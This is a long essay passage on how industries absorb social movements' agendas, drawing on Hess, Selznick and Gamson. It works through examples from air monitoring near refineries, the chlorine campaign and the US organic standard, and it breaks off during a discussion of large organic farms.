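# How industries absorb a movement's research agenda, from organic food and renewable energy to AI safety

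## What it means for an industry to absorb a movement's agenda

Social movements sometimes develop a technology, practice or line of research that an industry has neglected, and firms in that industry sometimes adopt it years later. David Hess, an American sociologist of science, divides this process into incorporation, in which established firms take up what a movement advocated, and transformation, in which they change its design, ownership or purpose to fit their existing products and systems. Absorption here means both together. Hess has traced the process in organic food, wind energy and open-source software, among other fields, and it may also describe how companies that build AI systems have taken up research on AI safety.

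Many of the activists who promoted renewable energy hoped for self-reliant, self-governing communities with their own energy systems. In a review of Hess's main book on the subject, which covers only the United States, Brian Martin (2007) reports that wind power spread mostly within the existing energy system and that governments and companies run most renewable installations. Whether getting turbines mostly without the communities counts as success depends on which the activists wanted more, and they probably did not all agree.

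### Undone science

Few movements set out to do research, but some turn to it because they need facts or working alternatives that nobody has produced. Martin gives the example of energy research, where governments and firms have spent heavily on nuclear power and much less on energy efficiency, so environmentalists who argue for efficiency lack the same authoritative backing. Hess and three co-authors, including Martin, first discussed such gaps as "undone science" in a 2002 article. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines the term as research that movements or other civil society organisations identify as potentially of broad social benefit, but that remains unfunded, incomplete or generally ignored.

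Scientists leave most possible questions unstudied, and nearly all of those omissions are harmless. A gap becomes undone science only when some group has noticed it and argued that filling it would matter, which is why *Undone science and social movements* (2015) classes it as a known unknown. Frickel and colleagues concede that some researchers and officials may see no value in the knowledge a movement considers missing. Calling a gap undone science therefore means taking a side in an argument about priorities.

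Frickel and colleagues say the gaps last because of how research is funded. Elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, and research has become expensive, so scientists tend to produce knowledge that rests on the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. Frickel and colleagues call this only a tendency, because there are many funders, elites disagree with one another, scientists keep some autonomy, and some projects need no outside grant. Hess has put the point more strongly elsewhere. In his 2016 book, which Raza quotes in *Science as Social Struggle*, he calls undone science "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality", and Hess (2018), in *Social Movements and Energy Democracy*, writes of dominant firms that attempt to block research on topics a movement cares about. The pattern of funding is decent evidence that topics are neglected, but a claim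 that research was blocked also requires evidence that somebody acted to stop it.

A movement that meets such a gap can press funders to fill it, find sympathetic scientists, or do the research itself. The best-documented example of a movement doing its own research in Frickel and colleagues comes from Gwen Ottinger, who volunteered as a technical helper with two environmental groups, in Oakland, California, and New Orleans, between 2001 and 2003. Both worked with people who live beside refineries and chemical plants. Residents suspected that the plants' emissions made them ill, but there was little research to tell them whether they were right. Regulators measured the air, but for a broad picture they took twenty-four-hour samples every sixth day. Residents worried most about the moments when a plant was burning off gas or had had an accident. In 1994 a Californian engineering firm designed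 a cheap sampler, known as the bucket, which captures air over a few minutes, and the Oakland group adapted it for use by many communities.

Laboratories analyse the bucket's contents by the same federal method they use for the regulators' steel canisters, and a US Environmental Protection Agency laboratory was able to test the bucket's quality. Activists could therefore answer the charge that the device itself had produced the chemicals. They had less success defending their conclusions from the readings. In 2001 the New Orleans group announced that a sample taken near the Orion refinery contained benzene at 29 times the legal limit. Louisiana's limits are averages over eight hours or a year, and Jim Hazlett, an official in the state's environmental department, complained that activists could not apply such data to an average. He was right, because a reading of a few minutes cannot show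 that a yearly average is too high. But the residents were asking whether the peaks harm people, and checking averages cannot answer that question.

A movement can have many enthusiastic members without having a research agenda of its own. Sahra Gibbon did fieldwork at a prominent British breast cancer research charity, including more than forty-five interviews and five focus groups. The women she met were committed fundraisers, but very few saw themselves as influencing what the charity studied, and some felt it would be wrong to try. Meanwhile, environmental causes of breast cancer stayed at the margins of mainstream research.

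### Hess's model

Movements can create products as well as research. Hess (2005), in *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements*, studies movements that promote an alternative technology or product together with policies that would help it. Drawing on three cases (nutritional therapies, wind energy and open-source software), he found roughly the following sequence.

1. Advocacy organisations ally with private firms, often small ones, that make or sell the alternative.
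2. Large corporations in the established industry begin to adopt it, by buying the small firms or by starting product lines of their own.
3. The corporations alter its design so that it works with their existing products and technological systems.
4. Several versions are now on offer, and disputes break out over which design is the right one. Hess calls these disputes "object conflicts".

The alliance in step 1, which Hess calls a symbiosis between advocates and the private sector, makes this kind of movement easy to absorb. A group allied with turbine makers helps create a product and a market that a larger company can enter, and a few companies it can buy, while a group that only protests creates nothing a corporation could sell. Absorption doesn't require anyone to want to weaken the movement. Even the redesign in step 3 can happen simply because a firm that already owns power lines, factories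 or a sales network will naturally prefer a version that uses them.

Object conflicts come late because they depend on the movement's success. While only enthusiasts make a thing, disagreement about its proper form stays inside the movement. Once large firms sell it too, the movement's organisations and the firms promote different objects under the same name. One of Hess's later articles is titled *What Is a Clean Bus?*, which is the kind of question these conflicts are about. An engine maker, a transit agency and an environmental group may all favour clean buses but disagree about which buses are clean. Such differences can also end in compromise. In *Organizing Organic*, Haedicke (2016) finds many compromises between rival visions in the organic food sector, from national regulation to the running of independent shops, and he argues that these less dramatic arrangements set the sector's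 long-term course.

In all three of Hess's cases, large firms took an interest in the alternative product. The cases show that the steps can occur in that order, but not how often alternative products go through them, because the sample leaves out products that no large firm wanted. Hess himself describes the sequence as a tendency.

Hess's later book, *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry* (2007), discusses these product movements alongside three other kinds. In the bookseller NHBS's summary of the four, industrial opposition movements fight a particular technology, such as nuclear energy. Technology- and product-oriented movements promote an alternative, such as organic food. Localism promotes local ownership, for instance through "buy local" campaigns. Access movements want a fairer distribution of goods and resources. Hess follows all four through agriculture, energy, waste and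 manufacturing, infrastructure and finance.

Hess later revised the scheme in the 2018 article, which sorts movements by their goals. Two kinds aim to change an industry's technology, by building up an alternative or by ending an existing technology, and two aim to change its social relations. Localism now belongs to a wider category of movements that seek to restructure ownership and decision-making, which also includes movements for cooperatives and public ownership. Hess adds that real movements usually mix these goals, and that the goals can conflict. For example, residents who oppose a nearby wind farm are an opposition movement, while the wind farm's supporters are promoting an alternative technology.

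Wind power activists often wanted both wind energy and community ownership, but a utility that builds a wind farm meets only the first goal. According to NHBS's summary, ownership structures change along with products in Hess's account, so one should expect industries to adopt the technical half of an agenda more fully than the half about control.

Hess found that movements most often won a partial victory. Martin reports that movements in Hess's book seldom win outright, and that dominant groups make some changes but far fewer than radical campaigners want. The movement against nuclear power, for example, greatly slowed the building of new plants but did not end the industry. Hess's own summary in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology* limits the finding to American movements for sustainability and justice. The finding may hold more widely, but Hess's book cannot establish that.

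### Two older accounts: Selznick and Gamson

Sociologists were studying how powerful organisations take in their critics long before Hess wrote. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South. Selznick used "cooptation" to mean bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability. Sometimes the organisation gives outsiders a visible role but little power, which he called formal cooptation. In informal cooptation, which is less visible and more consequential, it shares actual power with a group strong enough to endanger it. Established farming interests gained real influence over the TVA's agricultural programme this way, and the agency's policy changed as a result.

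People who use the word today tend to leave out that last part. They usually mean that an organisation brings its challengers inside and so weakens their challenge, whether or not anyone intends it. In Selznick's account, influence ran in both directions. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits his book with inspiring scholars to study organisations as sites of political struggle among interest groups.

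William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) classifies a sample of American protest groups by whether their opponents came to accept them as legitimate spokesmen for the people they claimed to represent, and by whether those people gained new advantages. A group could achieve either without the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | People it speaks for gain new advantages | They gain none |
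|---|---|---|
| Opponents accept the group as spokesman | Full response | Cooptation |
| Opponents do not accept it | Preemption | Collapse |

In preemption, the least familiar of these outcomes, the opponents grant some or all of what the group asked for without ever dealing with the group. In cooptation, as Gamson uses the term, the opponents include the group in discussions, but its people are no better off.

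A recent episode shows why it helps to keep the two questions separate. *Repairing Relations With Science* (Ottinger, 2026) describes how an air-quality agency in the San Francisco Bay Area invited prominent critics of a law to speak on a "community panel" at a kick-off meeting. One of them, Brian Butler of the advocacy group Greenaction, told the audience that the effort would have failed if it did not quickly reduce people's exposure to toxic air. In Gamson's terms, Butler already had a measure of acceptance because he was on the panel, but he refused to count that as an advantage.

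Gamson's scheme is hard to apply to wind power, however. Most people would agree that renewable energy won new advantages, but filling in that column requires first deciding whether a utility-owned wind farm is what the activists were asking for, and the scheme doesn't help with that. Gamson asks who gets recognition and benefits, and Selznick asks who gets inside the organization. Both treat the content of the demand as fixed while people argue over it.

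Hess adds that the object itself changes between the demand and the concession, so a movement can win something it would not have asked for. The argument then continues over technical specifications and definitions, which campaigners often know less well than engineers and product managers do. Sociologists of organisations have been slow to study this. Dolata (2025), in *The Sociotechnical Constitution of Fields*, complains that institutional theories of how industries and other fields change hardly mention technology, although it is an important driver of that change. He is criticising a different body of theory from Selznick's or Gamson's, but the omission is similar.

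Hess's model largely leaves out who takes part in decisions, which was Selznick's main concern. That older question still matters, because a company can hire a movement's researchers without changing any of its products.

### Why absorbed does not mean defeated

If firms and governments take over every initiative and fit it into what they were already doing, an activist might reasonably wonder what the effort was for. Martin raises this worry in his review but calls it much too pessimistic. On his reading, Hess doubts that movements and dominant interests have wholly separate agendas. Movements do change science and industry, though seldom in the way they planned, and these changes make the world better and give later movements something to build on. Hess similarly argues that movements generate scientific and technological change, as well as resisting it or demanding a share of it.

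Martin is a sympathetic reader (he helped write the article that introduced undone science), but the evidence in his review does not fully support his claim that movements made things better. That would require knowing what the industry would have done without the movement. Oil prices or a new material might have brought large firms to wind power anyway. Raza's review of Hess's 2016 book in the magazine *Science for the People* is harsher. He objects that Hess treats capitalism as a background condition and never seriously asks what science might look like in a different kind of society. On that view, Hess's model does not explain why movements win only partial victories, and a series of such victories may achieve very little.

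Raza has a point about the explanation, but he does not show that absorption is worthless. The campaign against chlorine, by contrast, was a real defeat. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the United States and Canada, argued that governments should presume all chlorinated industrial chemicals dangerous and that industry should give up most uses of chlorine. Frickel and colleagues include a study of this campaign by Jeff Howard. Regulators and the chemical industry insisted on judging one substance at a time. The campaigners replied that, with tens of thousands of substances or more, the research the regulators relied on had not been done and never could be. They wanted systematic work on alternatives to chlorine, but there were few trained scientists and not enough money for it.

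Industry fought the proposal bitterly, both governments refused to act, and by the mid-1990s its sponsors had stopped promoting it. Howard found no visible effect on policy anywhere in North America. A 2001 treaty did phase out twelve persistent pollutants, all chlorinated, and activists had good reason to celebrate it. But it listed each chemical on its own record, which was how industry wanted chemicals judged. No substantial firm took up the larger agenda, so there was nothing to redesign or fight over.

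The wind power activists seem much better off by comparison. Their technology exists, engineers know how to build it, and supporters of community ownership can still argue about who should own the turbines. This is roughly what Martin means by laying the basis for future movements. It only works where the movement still has people and organisations outside the industry who can make the argument, which varies from case to case.

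### Four questions for each case

Hess, Selznick and Gamson together suggest four things to ask whenever an industry appears to have absorbed a movement's agenda:

1. What did the industry adopt?
2. Who carried it in?
3. What did the firms change?
4. What did the movement keep, and what did it lose?

These questions can be applied to a later episode in the air-sampling story. In Norco, Louisiana, residents used buckets to document very high concentrations of toxic compounds in their neighbourhood, and in 2002 Shell Chemical began an extensive programme of air monitoring there. Shell adopted the practice of measuring the air where people live, which residents had previously done themselves. The answer to the first question should be that narrow, because a looser one, such as "Shell accepted the residents' concerns", would hide what the third question is meant to bring out.

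Shell adopted the practice itself after the residents' results had become hard to ignore. In other cases, regulators, start-ups, newly hired staff or a competitor may bring a practice into the industry. Raza cites Hess's example of Iceland Foods, which saw an opportunity in public hostility to genetically modified food and marketed alternatives. It matters who brings a practice in because firms are divided internally. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of six German drug companies in the 1980s, found that the movement against genetic engineering weakened the managers who championed biotechnology, split company leaderships and made investment look riskier, with effects that differed from firm to firm. A movement that wants a firm to start something, rather than stop it as this one did, presumably also depends on champions within the firm and on their staying in favour.

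The residents had measured peaks, but Shell's programme measures long-term averages. A press release could describe both kinds of air monitoring in identical words, yet they help answer different questions about health. Frickel and colleagues note that when bucket results led companies or regulators to monitor further, they did so to check the activists' findings and to find and repair what they took to be isolated faults. They did not usually ask whether normal operations endanger the people next door.

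The residents kept something valuable, since data on the air beside a chemical plant are rare, but they lost control of the research question. Shell's averages reveal little about what people breathe in the minutes when a plant is flaring, which is what the residents had started using the buckets to measure.

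## How a legal standard decided what counted as organic

No law defined air monitoring, so Shell could take up the practice and measure something different. In 1990, Congress passed a legal definition of "organic", partly at the request of organic farmers in the United States. The definition protected them from sellers who used the word loosely. It also determined which of the movement's aims the word would cover and who could change the definition later.

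In *Business as Usual*, Clark describes a traditional organic philosophy that combined care for the soil with small farms, mixed cropping, local supply chains, fair labour, gender equality and the survival of rural communities. The early advocates, such as Eve Balfour and Albert Howard in Britain and J.I. Rodale in the United States, wrote mainly about soil and ecology. The movement took on most of its social aims in the 1960s. Clark is a critic of corporate organic food, and probably few farms ever met all the aims she lists. Some growers wanted a new society while others mostly wanted to stop spraying, and they didn't have to settle this difference as long as "organic" was an informal term.

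### From a way of farming to a checklist

An organic tomato looks like any other but costs more, so somebody has to vouch for the farm. Growers first did this for each other. In 1973 a group of them founded California Certified Organic Farmers, whose members visited one another's fields. Other private certifiers followed, and by 1990 some twenty states had passed organic laws. Each programme had its own rules, so a company that bought oats certified under one and raisins certified under another had to work out whether the rules matched.

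A certifier's inspector typically visits a farm once a year. In a day she can read the receipts for fertiliser and seed, look in the storage shed, compare the harvest with the sales, and take a sample to test for pesticide residues. She cannot see whether the soil is healthier than it was five years ago. Certifiers therefore wrote their soil rules as practices, such as rotating crops and spreading compost, and assumed the practices would work. A ban on a substance is much easier to check, because one receipt can prove a breach. People who write audits for AI developers face a similar choice between checking what matters and checking what an outsider can verify.

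Ease of inspection largely explains why the rules about inputs survived, but not why the social aims disappeared. An inspector could check a farm's acreage more easily than the fertility of its soil. Wages are documented too, and auditors inspect plantations against the international fair trade body's standard for hired labour. The organic standard could therefore have included requirements for small farms and fair labour.

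Acreage caps and wage rules probably stayed out of the organic standard because too few people with influence wanted them. A cap would have excluded growers who already sold organic food, and a wage rule would have raised costs on small farms whose owners barely paid themselves. Shoppers mostly wanted food without pesticides.

### The act of 1990 and the draft of 1997

The Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 has three stated purposes: to set national standards for marketing food as organic, to assure consumers that the standard is consistent, and to make trade between states easier. None of them concerns farmers' incomes or farm workers. Under the act a grower may not use synthetic substances, apart from listed exceptions, must have kept prohibited substances off the land for three years, and must follow a written plan that an accredited certifier approves and inspects. The act assigned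 the detailed rules to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which had spent decades promoting the kind of farming that organic growers rejected.

USDA took seven years to publish a draft, which appeared in December 1997. The draft left open whether organic farmers and food companies could use genetic engineering, irradiation, and fertiliser made from sewage sludge, and USDA asked the public for its views. It received more than 275,000 comments, which were overwhelmingly hostile. In 1998 Dan Glickman, the agriculture secretary, announced that the rule would exclude all three. USDA published a new draft in March 2000 and a final rule that December, which came fully into force in October 2002.

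The comment campaign is good evidence that a movement can defend its own definition from outside. The movement could reach people through food co-operatives, natural food shops and mailing lists, and its demand was simple. Each of the three bans was short enough to write on a postcard, and an inspector could enforce it. Commenters on the later draft also asked for fair labour standards. USDA replied that other laws dealt with labour and that the act gave it no authority over the matter. USDA was probably right about the wording of the act, so the time to win that argument was 1990, when Congress passed it.

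| The movement's aim | Outcome | Under the federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic pesticides or fertilisers | Kept | Growers may use only the synthetics on a national list |
| No genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge | Kept | All three are off limits |
| Healthy soil | Kept as practices | Growers must rotate crops and manage fertility; USDA exempts crops that grow without soil |
| Animals living outdoors | Kept, vaguely | Animals must have access to the outdoors; exact space for poultry came only in 2023 |
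| Mixed cropping | Partly kept | Growers must rotate crops but may plant very large fields of one crop |
| Small farms | Dropped | A certified farm can be any size |
| Local supply | Dropped | Food may travel any distance |
| Fair labour and gender equality | Dropped | Only general employment law applies |
| Rural communities | Dropped | No provision |

Under the American organic standard, the inspector looks at the farm, and an organic tomato need not differ from a conventional one. Clark's argument that corporations have replaced an interest in how food is produced with a technical definition of the end product is therefore not quite right for this standard. The standard did narrow which parts of the process counted, keeping what the farmer puts on the field and dropping who picks the crop and on what terms.

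The federal rule also limited what certifiers could require. Growers had set up certification to judge one another's farming, and before 2002 a strict certifier could require more than its rivals did. Now a certifier may not require anything beyond the federal rule from the farms that use its mark. A Massachusetts certifier refused to certify the Country Hen, an egg company whose birds would get porches instead of open ground. The company appealed to USDA and won, and in 2007 a federal court held that the certifier had no right to contest USDA's decision.

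### The board and its list

Congress gave the movement a formal role in setting organic standards through the National Organic Standards Board (NOSB), a panel of fifteen volunteers that advises the secretary of agriculture. By law, four members are organic farmers, two handle or process organic food, one is a retailer, three are experts in environmental protection, three represent the public or consumers, one is a scientist and one works for a certifier. In Selznick's terms, this looks like formal cooptation, but the board has some real power because the secretary may not permit a synthetic substance unless the board has proposed it.

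The secretary also chooses the members, and campaigners have disputed whether some appointees belong in their seats. In 2006 two writers for the Organic Consumers Association, a campaign group, accused USDA of trying to pack the board with people from corporate agribusiness.

Much of the board's work concerns the National List, which names the synthetic substances that organic producers may use and the natural ones they may not. Anyone can petition to change it. A subcommittee studies the substance, often with a commissioned technical report, the public comments, and the full board votes, with a two-thirds majority needed to pass a motion. For a synthetic, the members must judge whether it harms health or the environment, whether a natural substitute exists, and whether its use is consistent with organic farming. USDA then drafts a rule, takes comments again, and decides. The process can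 be slow. USDA's *National Organic Program* (2026), published that March, proposes letting crop growers use carbon dioxide and livestock farmers use the painkiller meloxicam, among other changes, based on board recommendations from as far back as October 2021.

Every listing also expires after five years unless the board reviews it and the secretary renews it. Until 2013, a synthetic dropped off the list unless two-thirds of the board voted to keep it. USDA then reversed the default, and a substance now stays unless two-thirds vote to remove it. The act itself had not changed, but a minority of six could now preserve a listing instead of ending it. Renewal has become routine for most substances, and USDA renewed 56 in a single notice in February 2026.

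Even a successful vote to remove a substance may have no effect, and the best example is carrageenan, a thickener made from seaweed. Critics say it inflames the gut, while food safety authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada consider the food-grade form safe. According to National Law Review's *National Organic Standards Board Votes to Recommend Delisting of Carrageenan* (2026), the board voted to remove it in 2016, but USDA overruled the vote and later renewed the listing again until 2028. The board voted against it a second time in October 2026. By mid-November USDA had reportedly decided to act but had announced nothing.

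The board has more power when it refuses something. In 2023 the Biodegradable Products Institute, an industry body, petitioned for organic compost to include any material that met an industry test for compostability, which would have let in synthetic packaging as a class. According to National Law Review's *NOSB Opines on BPI Petition Concerning Synthetic Polymers in Organics Compost* (2026), the board declined in January 2026, citing undisclosed additives and possible contamination with persistent fluorinated chemicals, and offered to consider materials one at a time. The institute said the board's technical report was wrong about the science of compost. In the chlorine dispute, industry wanted each substance judged separately and campaigners wanted to judge the whole class. Here the positions were reversed, presumably because organic rules ban synthetic substances by default while chemicals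 laws allow them, and the side that benefits from the default prefers to argue case by case.

This arrangement also shapes what the board discusses. The National Organic Standards Board's *Tentative Fall 2026 Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists many votes on single substances, such as chlorine dioxide and sodium lactate. A board with this agenda is well placed to guard the purity of inputs but has little time or authority for anything else.

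### A blueberry farmer goes to court

The act's ban on synthetics was in one respect stricter than the rule USDA wrote. Arthur Harvey, who grew organic blueberries in Maine and inspected organic farms, noticed this and sued the agriculture secretary, Ann Veneman. In January 2005 a federal appeals court agreed with him on three points. The act did not allow synthetic ingredients in processed food with the organic label, although USDA had listed several dozen as allowed, including xanthan gum and ascorbic acid. USDA had given manufacturers too much freedom to use conventional ingredients when they found no organic version. And its rule let dairy herds converting to organic production eat partly conventional feed for too long.

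Food manufacturers said the ruling would strip the seal from a large share of processed organic food, and the Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, asked Congress for help. The Organic Consumers Association and many small producers argued that if the act barred synthetics from organic food, manufacturers should reformulate or settle for a lesser label.

USDA had taken twelve years to turn the act into a working rule, but Congress undid Harvey's main victory in ten months. In November 2005 it amended the act in an agricultural spending bill, without a hearing on the change. Manufacturers could again use listed synthetics, and dairy farmers could feed converting herds on crops from land that was also still in conversion.

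Harvey had won by holding the government to the text of its own law, so changing the text could undo his victory. By 2005 several of the largest American food companies owned organic brands and had reason to care about the wording. The change to the law preserved many products that shoppers were happily buying, and the synthetics involved were mostly ordinary food additives. But it also moved the boundary of what counted as organic in the manufacturers' favour, and it bypassed the board.

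### Does an organic plant need soil?

Hydroponic growers feed their plants with nutrients dissolved in water, with the roots either bare or in containers of a material such as coconut fibre. They can use approved fertilisers and avoid synthetic pesticides, so they pass nearly all of the checks on inputs. Howard and Balfour would have struggled to recognise the result as organic, because their central idea was that a farmer should feed the soil and let the soil feed the plant.

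This is an object conflict of the sort Hess describes, and both sides can quote the act. Opponents of hydroponics cite a clause that requires a farm's organic plan to foster soil fertility, mainly by managing the soil's organic content. USDA answers that the clause applies only where there is soil, and that the act nowhere requires every crop to grow in it. Supporters add that hydroponics saves water and land. The opponents' strongest argument is historical. Early organic farmers banned certain substances for the sake of the soil, so a standard that doesn't require soil keeps the bans without the original reason for them. European Union organic rules require crops to grow in the ground, with a few exceptions.

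In 2010 the National Organic Standards Board recommended excluding hydroponic crops from organic certification. USDA never wrote the rule, and some certifiers approved hydroponic farms while others refused. By the time the board took up the question again in November 2017, large berry and tomato growers had built their operations around containers. A motion to ban hydroponics received seven of fifteen votes, three short of the two-thirds it needed.

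The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, petitioned USDA to ban organic certification of hydroponic crops. When USDA refused, the group sued along with several long-established organic farms. A federal court ruled for USDA in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. The judges ruled only that USDA's reading of the act was reasonable, which settled the case without deciding whether hydroponic tomatoes are truly organic.

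### Do firms weaken a standard after they enter?

Jaffee and Howard (2010), in *Corporate cooptation of organic and fair trade standards*, offer a general explanation for episodes like the 2005 amendment. They argue that alternatives such as organic food threaten the way large firms make money because they require firms to bear environmental costs that normally fall on others. When the alternatives succeed, they attract those same firms, which enter the market and help set and renegotiate the standards, partly to sell more and partly to defuse the threat to their usual pricing, labour and production. Jaffee and Howard draw on movement members' complaints of cooptation, and cite Gamson alongside economists' work on regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates.

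A looser rule on outdoor space saves an egg company with a million hens a lot of money on every future dozen, but a small farmer whose hens already live on pasture saves nothing, and the organic label no longer sets her eggs apart.

Jaffee and Howard compare organic food with fair trade, which developed its standard differently, with private organisations writing the rules. Fair trade groups wanted to give farmers in poor countries a better deal, mainly through a minimum price. When Jaffee and Howard published, an international body, Fairtrade Labelling Organizations, recognised about twenty national ones, which licensed companies to use the label. Jaffee and Howard find both similarities and differences in how corporations dealt with the two standards.

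The difference in ownership seems especially important. Since 2002 a company that wants easier organic rules has had to persuade USDA or Congress, but once it succeeds the change binds everyone, including the farmers who fought it. Nobody in the United States has that kind of control over the phrase "fair trade". At the end of 2011, after Jaffee and Howard's article, the American licensing body, by then called Fair Trade USA, left the international system and opened its coffee label to large estates, which the international rules had excluded in favour of small farmers' cooperatives. Its critics were not bound by the change, and they kept or founded other labels. Powerful members can undermine a private standard by leaving it and a legal standard by lobbying to change it. It is hard to say which is worse, though the public can at least comment on a federal rule.

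Fair trade also shows how little a company has to change to join a movement's standard. A coffee roaster could license one blend, buy the rest of its coffee as before and still put the label in its advertising. The organic rule has a similar gap, since it certifies particular farms and products, and a company can sell organic and conventional eggs side by side.

### Rules that became stricter

If firms simply wore standards down after entering, the American rules should have gone on loosening after 2010. Three important ones became tighter.

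In 2022 USDA limited dairy farms to a single conversion of a conventional herd to organic. Under the earlier rules, some dairies had kept bringing conventionally raised animals into organic herds, which is cheaper than raising organic calves. In January 2023 USDA published an anti-fraud rule, after investigators and journalists had exposed large sales of conventional grain as organic. Since March 2024 the rule has required certification for many brokers and traders who had worked outside the system, an electronic certificate for every organic import, and some unannounced inspections by certifiers.

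The third rule, on livestock, was the hardest to pass. Porches like the Country Hen's had become common at large egg operations. *Fighting Among Corporate Organic Factions Places Organic Animal Welfare in Limbo* (Common Dreams, 2017), a watchdog's statement, described them as small, with concrete floors and ceilings, and accused conventional egg companies that had invested in organic confinement of lobbying against reform. USDA finished a rule with real outdoor requirements in January 2017, at the end of the Obama administration. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2018, arguing that the organic act gave USDA no power over animal welfare. The Organic Trade Association sued, and in March 2020 a federal court agreed that the withdrawal rested on a flawed analysis, as The Daily Intake's *US District Court Orders USDA to Revise Errors* (2020) reported. The Biden administration reversed USDA's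 legal position and issued a new rule in November 2023.

USDA justified it more by the interests of shoppers than by those of hens. Its summary of benefits starts with the gap between what producers and consumers know, then turns to the value that consistent minimum standards add to organic products. Those are the purposes Congress wrote into the act in 1990. An aim that enters the standard this way has to be accepted as something customers think they are paying for.

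The rule was still in force in spring 2026, but USDA was reviewing it under an order to cut regulation and said it had made no decision, according to Agri-Pulse's *Organic sector pushes USDA to keep animal welfare rule intact*. Existing poultry farms have until 2029 to meet its main space requirements, so USDA could repeal the rule before conditions change for many hens. The National Chicken Council, which represents chicken companies, wants USDA to drop the requirement for one foot of exit door per 360 birds and the indoor limit of five pounds of bird per square foot. It argues that outdoor access exposes flocks to avian influenza, that the limits are expensive, and that the rule goes beyond traditional organic requirements, which in its view concern "the types of substances that may be administered or fed to the birds."

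That last complaint shows how the input list can become the definition of organic. The chicken companies can now cite the list as the tradition and treat animal welfare as an outside addition, though they did not make the list important.

On the other side, the Organic Trade Association, Perdue Farms, Whole Foods Market and Danone US wrote to the agriculture secretary in April 2026 to defend the rule. Jaffee and Howard's argument would lead one to suspect large firms like these, and Perdue is one of the country's biggest chicken producers. The association had helped to loosen the act in 2005 but has spent years in court defending a stricter livestock rule. Both positions make commercial sense, because synthetic thickeners let its members sell more products, while keeping hens on porches endangers customers' trust in how organic animals are treated. In the association's own 2026 market report,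 51% of American consumers said organic products protect animal welfare, as did 67% of the most committed buyers.

Jaffee and Howard are therefore right that firms entering a market try to shape its standards, but whether a firm wants stricter or weaker rules depends on what it has invested. Companies that have paid for compliance may want a rule strict enough to keep out cheaper rivals. Conventional producers with a small organic line have much less to lose from a weaker label. The three strict rules also barely change the table above, because they tightened what was already in the standard and did not address farm size or wages.

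The anti-fraud rule confirmed that groups of small growers may share one certificate, with an outside inspector visiting only a sample of the farms. Such groups are common among coffee and cocoa farmers abroad. Pratum Farm, an organic hazelnut grower in Oregon, sued, arguing that group certification favoured imports. The Packer's *Appeals Court Upholds USDA Certification* reports that the farm lost on appeal. Group certification may be the only affordable way for poor farmers to enter the market, and it is one of the few special provisions for small producers in the federal system.

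The system around the rules has weakened since 2025. The USDA's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda, Spring 2025* (2025) listed a plan to rescind a rule on organic mushrooms and pet food that was only months old. The department has since withdrawn the rule, and the Organic Trade Association objects in *OTA Defends Role of NOSB in Organic Rulemaking* that it did so without consulting the National Organic Standards Board. The association has made that complaint central to its renewed lawsuit, since the department didn't consult the board about the 2018 withdrawal either.

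The government shutdown in autumn 2025 postponed a board meeting. The board met online for two days the following January without hearing speakers, according to the Cornucopia Institute's *Recap of the Rescheduled Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* (2026). Trade and farm groups quoted in Morrison's *Washington Developments Affecting Organic Agriculture* (2026) also reported a federal funding freeze that halted organic research and market programmes, with delays continuing into 2026. These disruptions did not change the standard, but the board's right to be consulted has little effect if it cannot meet or the department does not ask for its advice.

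### A second label

Growers who think the federal label has failed them cannot easily fix it through their certifier, because federal rules limit what certifiers may require. They can leave the seal off or add another label run by a separate organisation. Eden Foods, an old organic brand, left the seal off and published its reasons in 2006.

The best-known of these, the Real Organic Project, grew out of the hydroponics vote. Dave Chapman, a Vermont tomato grower who had campaigned for growing organic crops in soil, founded it with other farmers in the months after November 2017. A farm must already hold USDA certification, and the project then checks that its crops grow in the ground and its animals live on pasture. The project relies on donations and does not charge farmers. By the mid-2020s it had certified roughly a thousand farms, perhaps one in sixteen of the certified organic farms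 in the country. Sales are hard to infer from that count, and good evidence is lacking on how many shoppers recognise the label.

Regenerative Organic Certified, which the Rodale Institute started with the companies Patagonia and Dr. Bronner's, also builds on the federal seal and adds requirements for animal welfare and the treatment of workers. Food Justice Certified, from the Agricultural Justice Project, focuses on labour and fair dealing between farmers and buyers. Together, these labels cover much of what the 1990 act left out, for farms that choose to join.

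Groups that add a private label to organic food have to teach shoppers another term. In the Organic Trade Association's survey, 61% of people who had bought no organic food in the past year were unsure what the existing label guaranteed, although a federal agency has backed it since 2002. The groups have to explain both what their own label means and why the government's is not enough, and the second explanation may put some people off organic food altogether. They accept that risk because they would otherwise share a name with farms they don't consider organic.

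## What happened to organic farming when large producers entered

Neither California's organic law nor the federal rule limited the size of an organic farm. In 1995 one company in the state grew only carrots on 45,000 acres, and 1,500 of those acres were organic. A farm like that can obey every rule on inputs and still resemble the agriculture that the movement set out to replace. Sociologists use the term conventionalization for organic farming coming to resemble the conventional farming it opposed, and since the late 1990s they have debated how often this happens and whether the large farms harm the small ones that were there first.

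### From a price premium to a land price

The argument began at the University of California, Berkeley. *Consolidating the Commodity Chain* (Buck, Getz and Guthman, 1996) drew on about seventy interviews with farmers, processors, distributors and officials in northern California's organic vegetable trade. A journal version, *From Farm to Table* (1997), brought the argument to the attention of other sociologists. Julie Guthman, a geographer, then interviewed roughly 150 growers for the research behind *Agrarian Dreams* (2004), which makes the case most fully.

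Organic vegetables sell at a premium, which attracts growers who would not otherwise farm organically. The three-year wait for certification makes converting a field slow and expensive, so fields that already qualify are worth more. Buck and colleagues describe a large lettuce company that bought two certified tracts instead of converting its own land. The sellers presumably received part of the organic premium.

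Land costs roughly what the next buyer or tenant expects to earn from it. If a nearby grower can make good money from organic salad mix, a landowner will ask for a rent that a salad grower could pay. A neighbour who rotates many crops has to match that rent or leave. The figures below are hypothetical and are in dollars per acre per year.

| | Mixed rotation | Salad mix |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6,000 | 9,000 |
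| Growing costs | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Profit when rent is 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Profit when rent is 1,500 | –500 | 500 |
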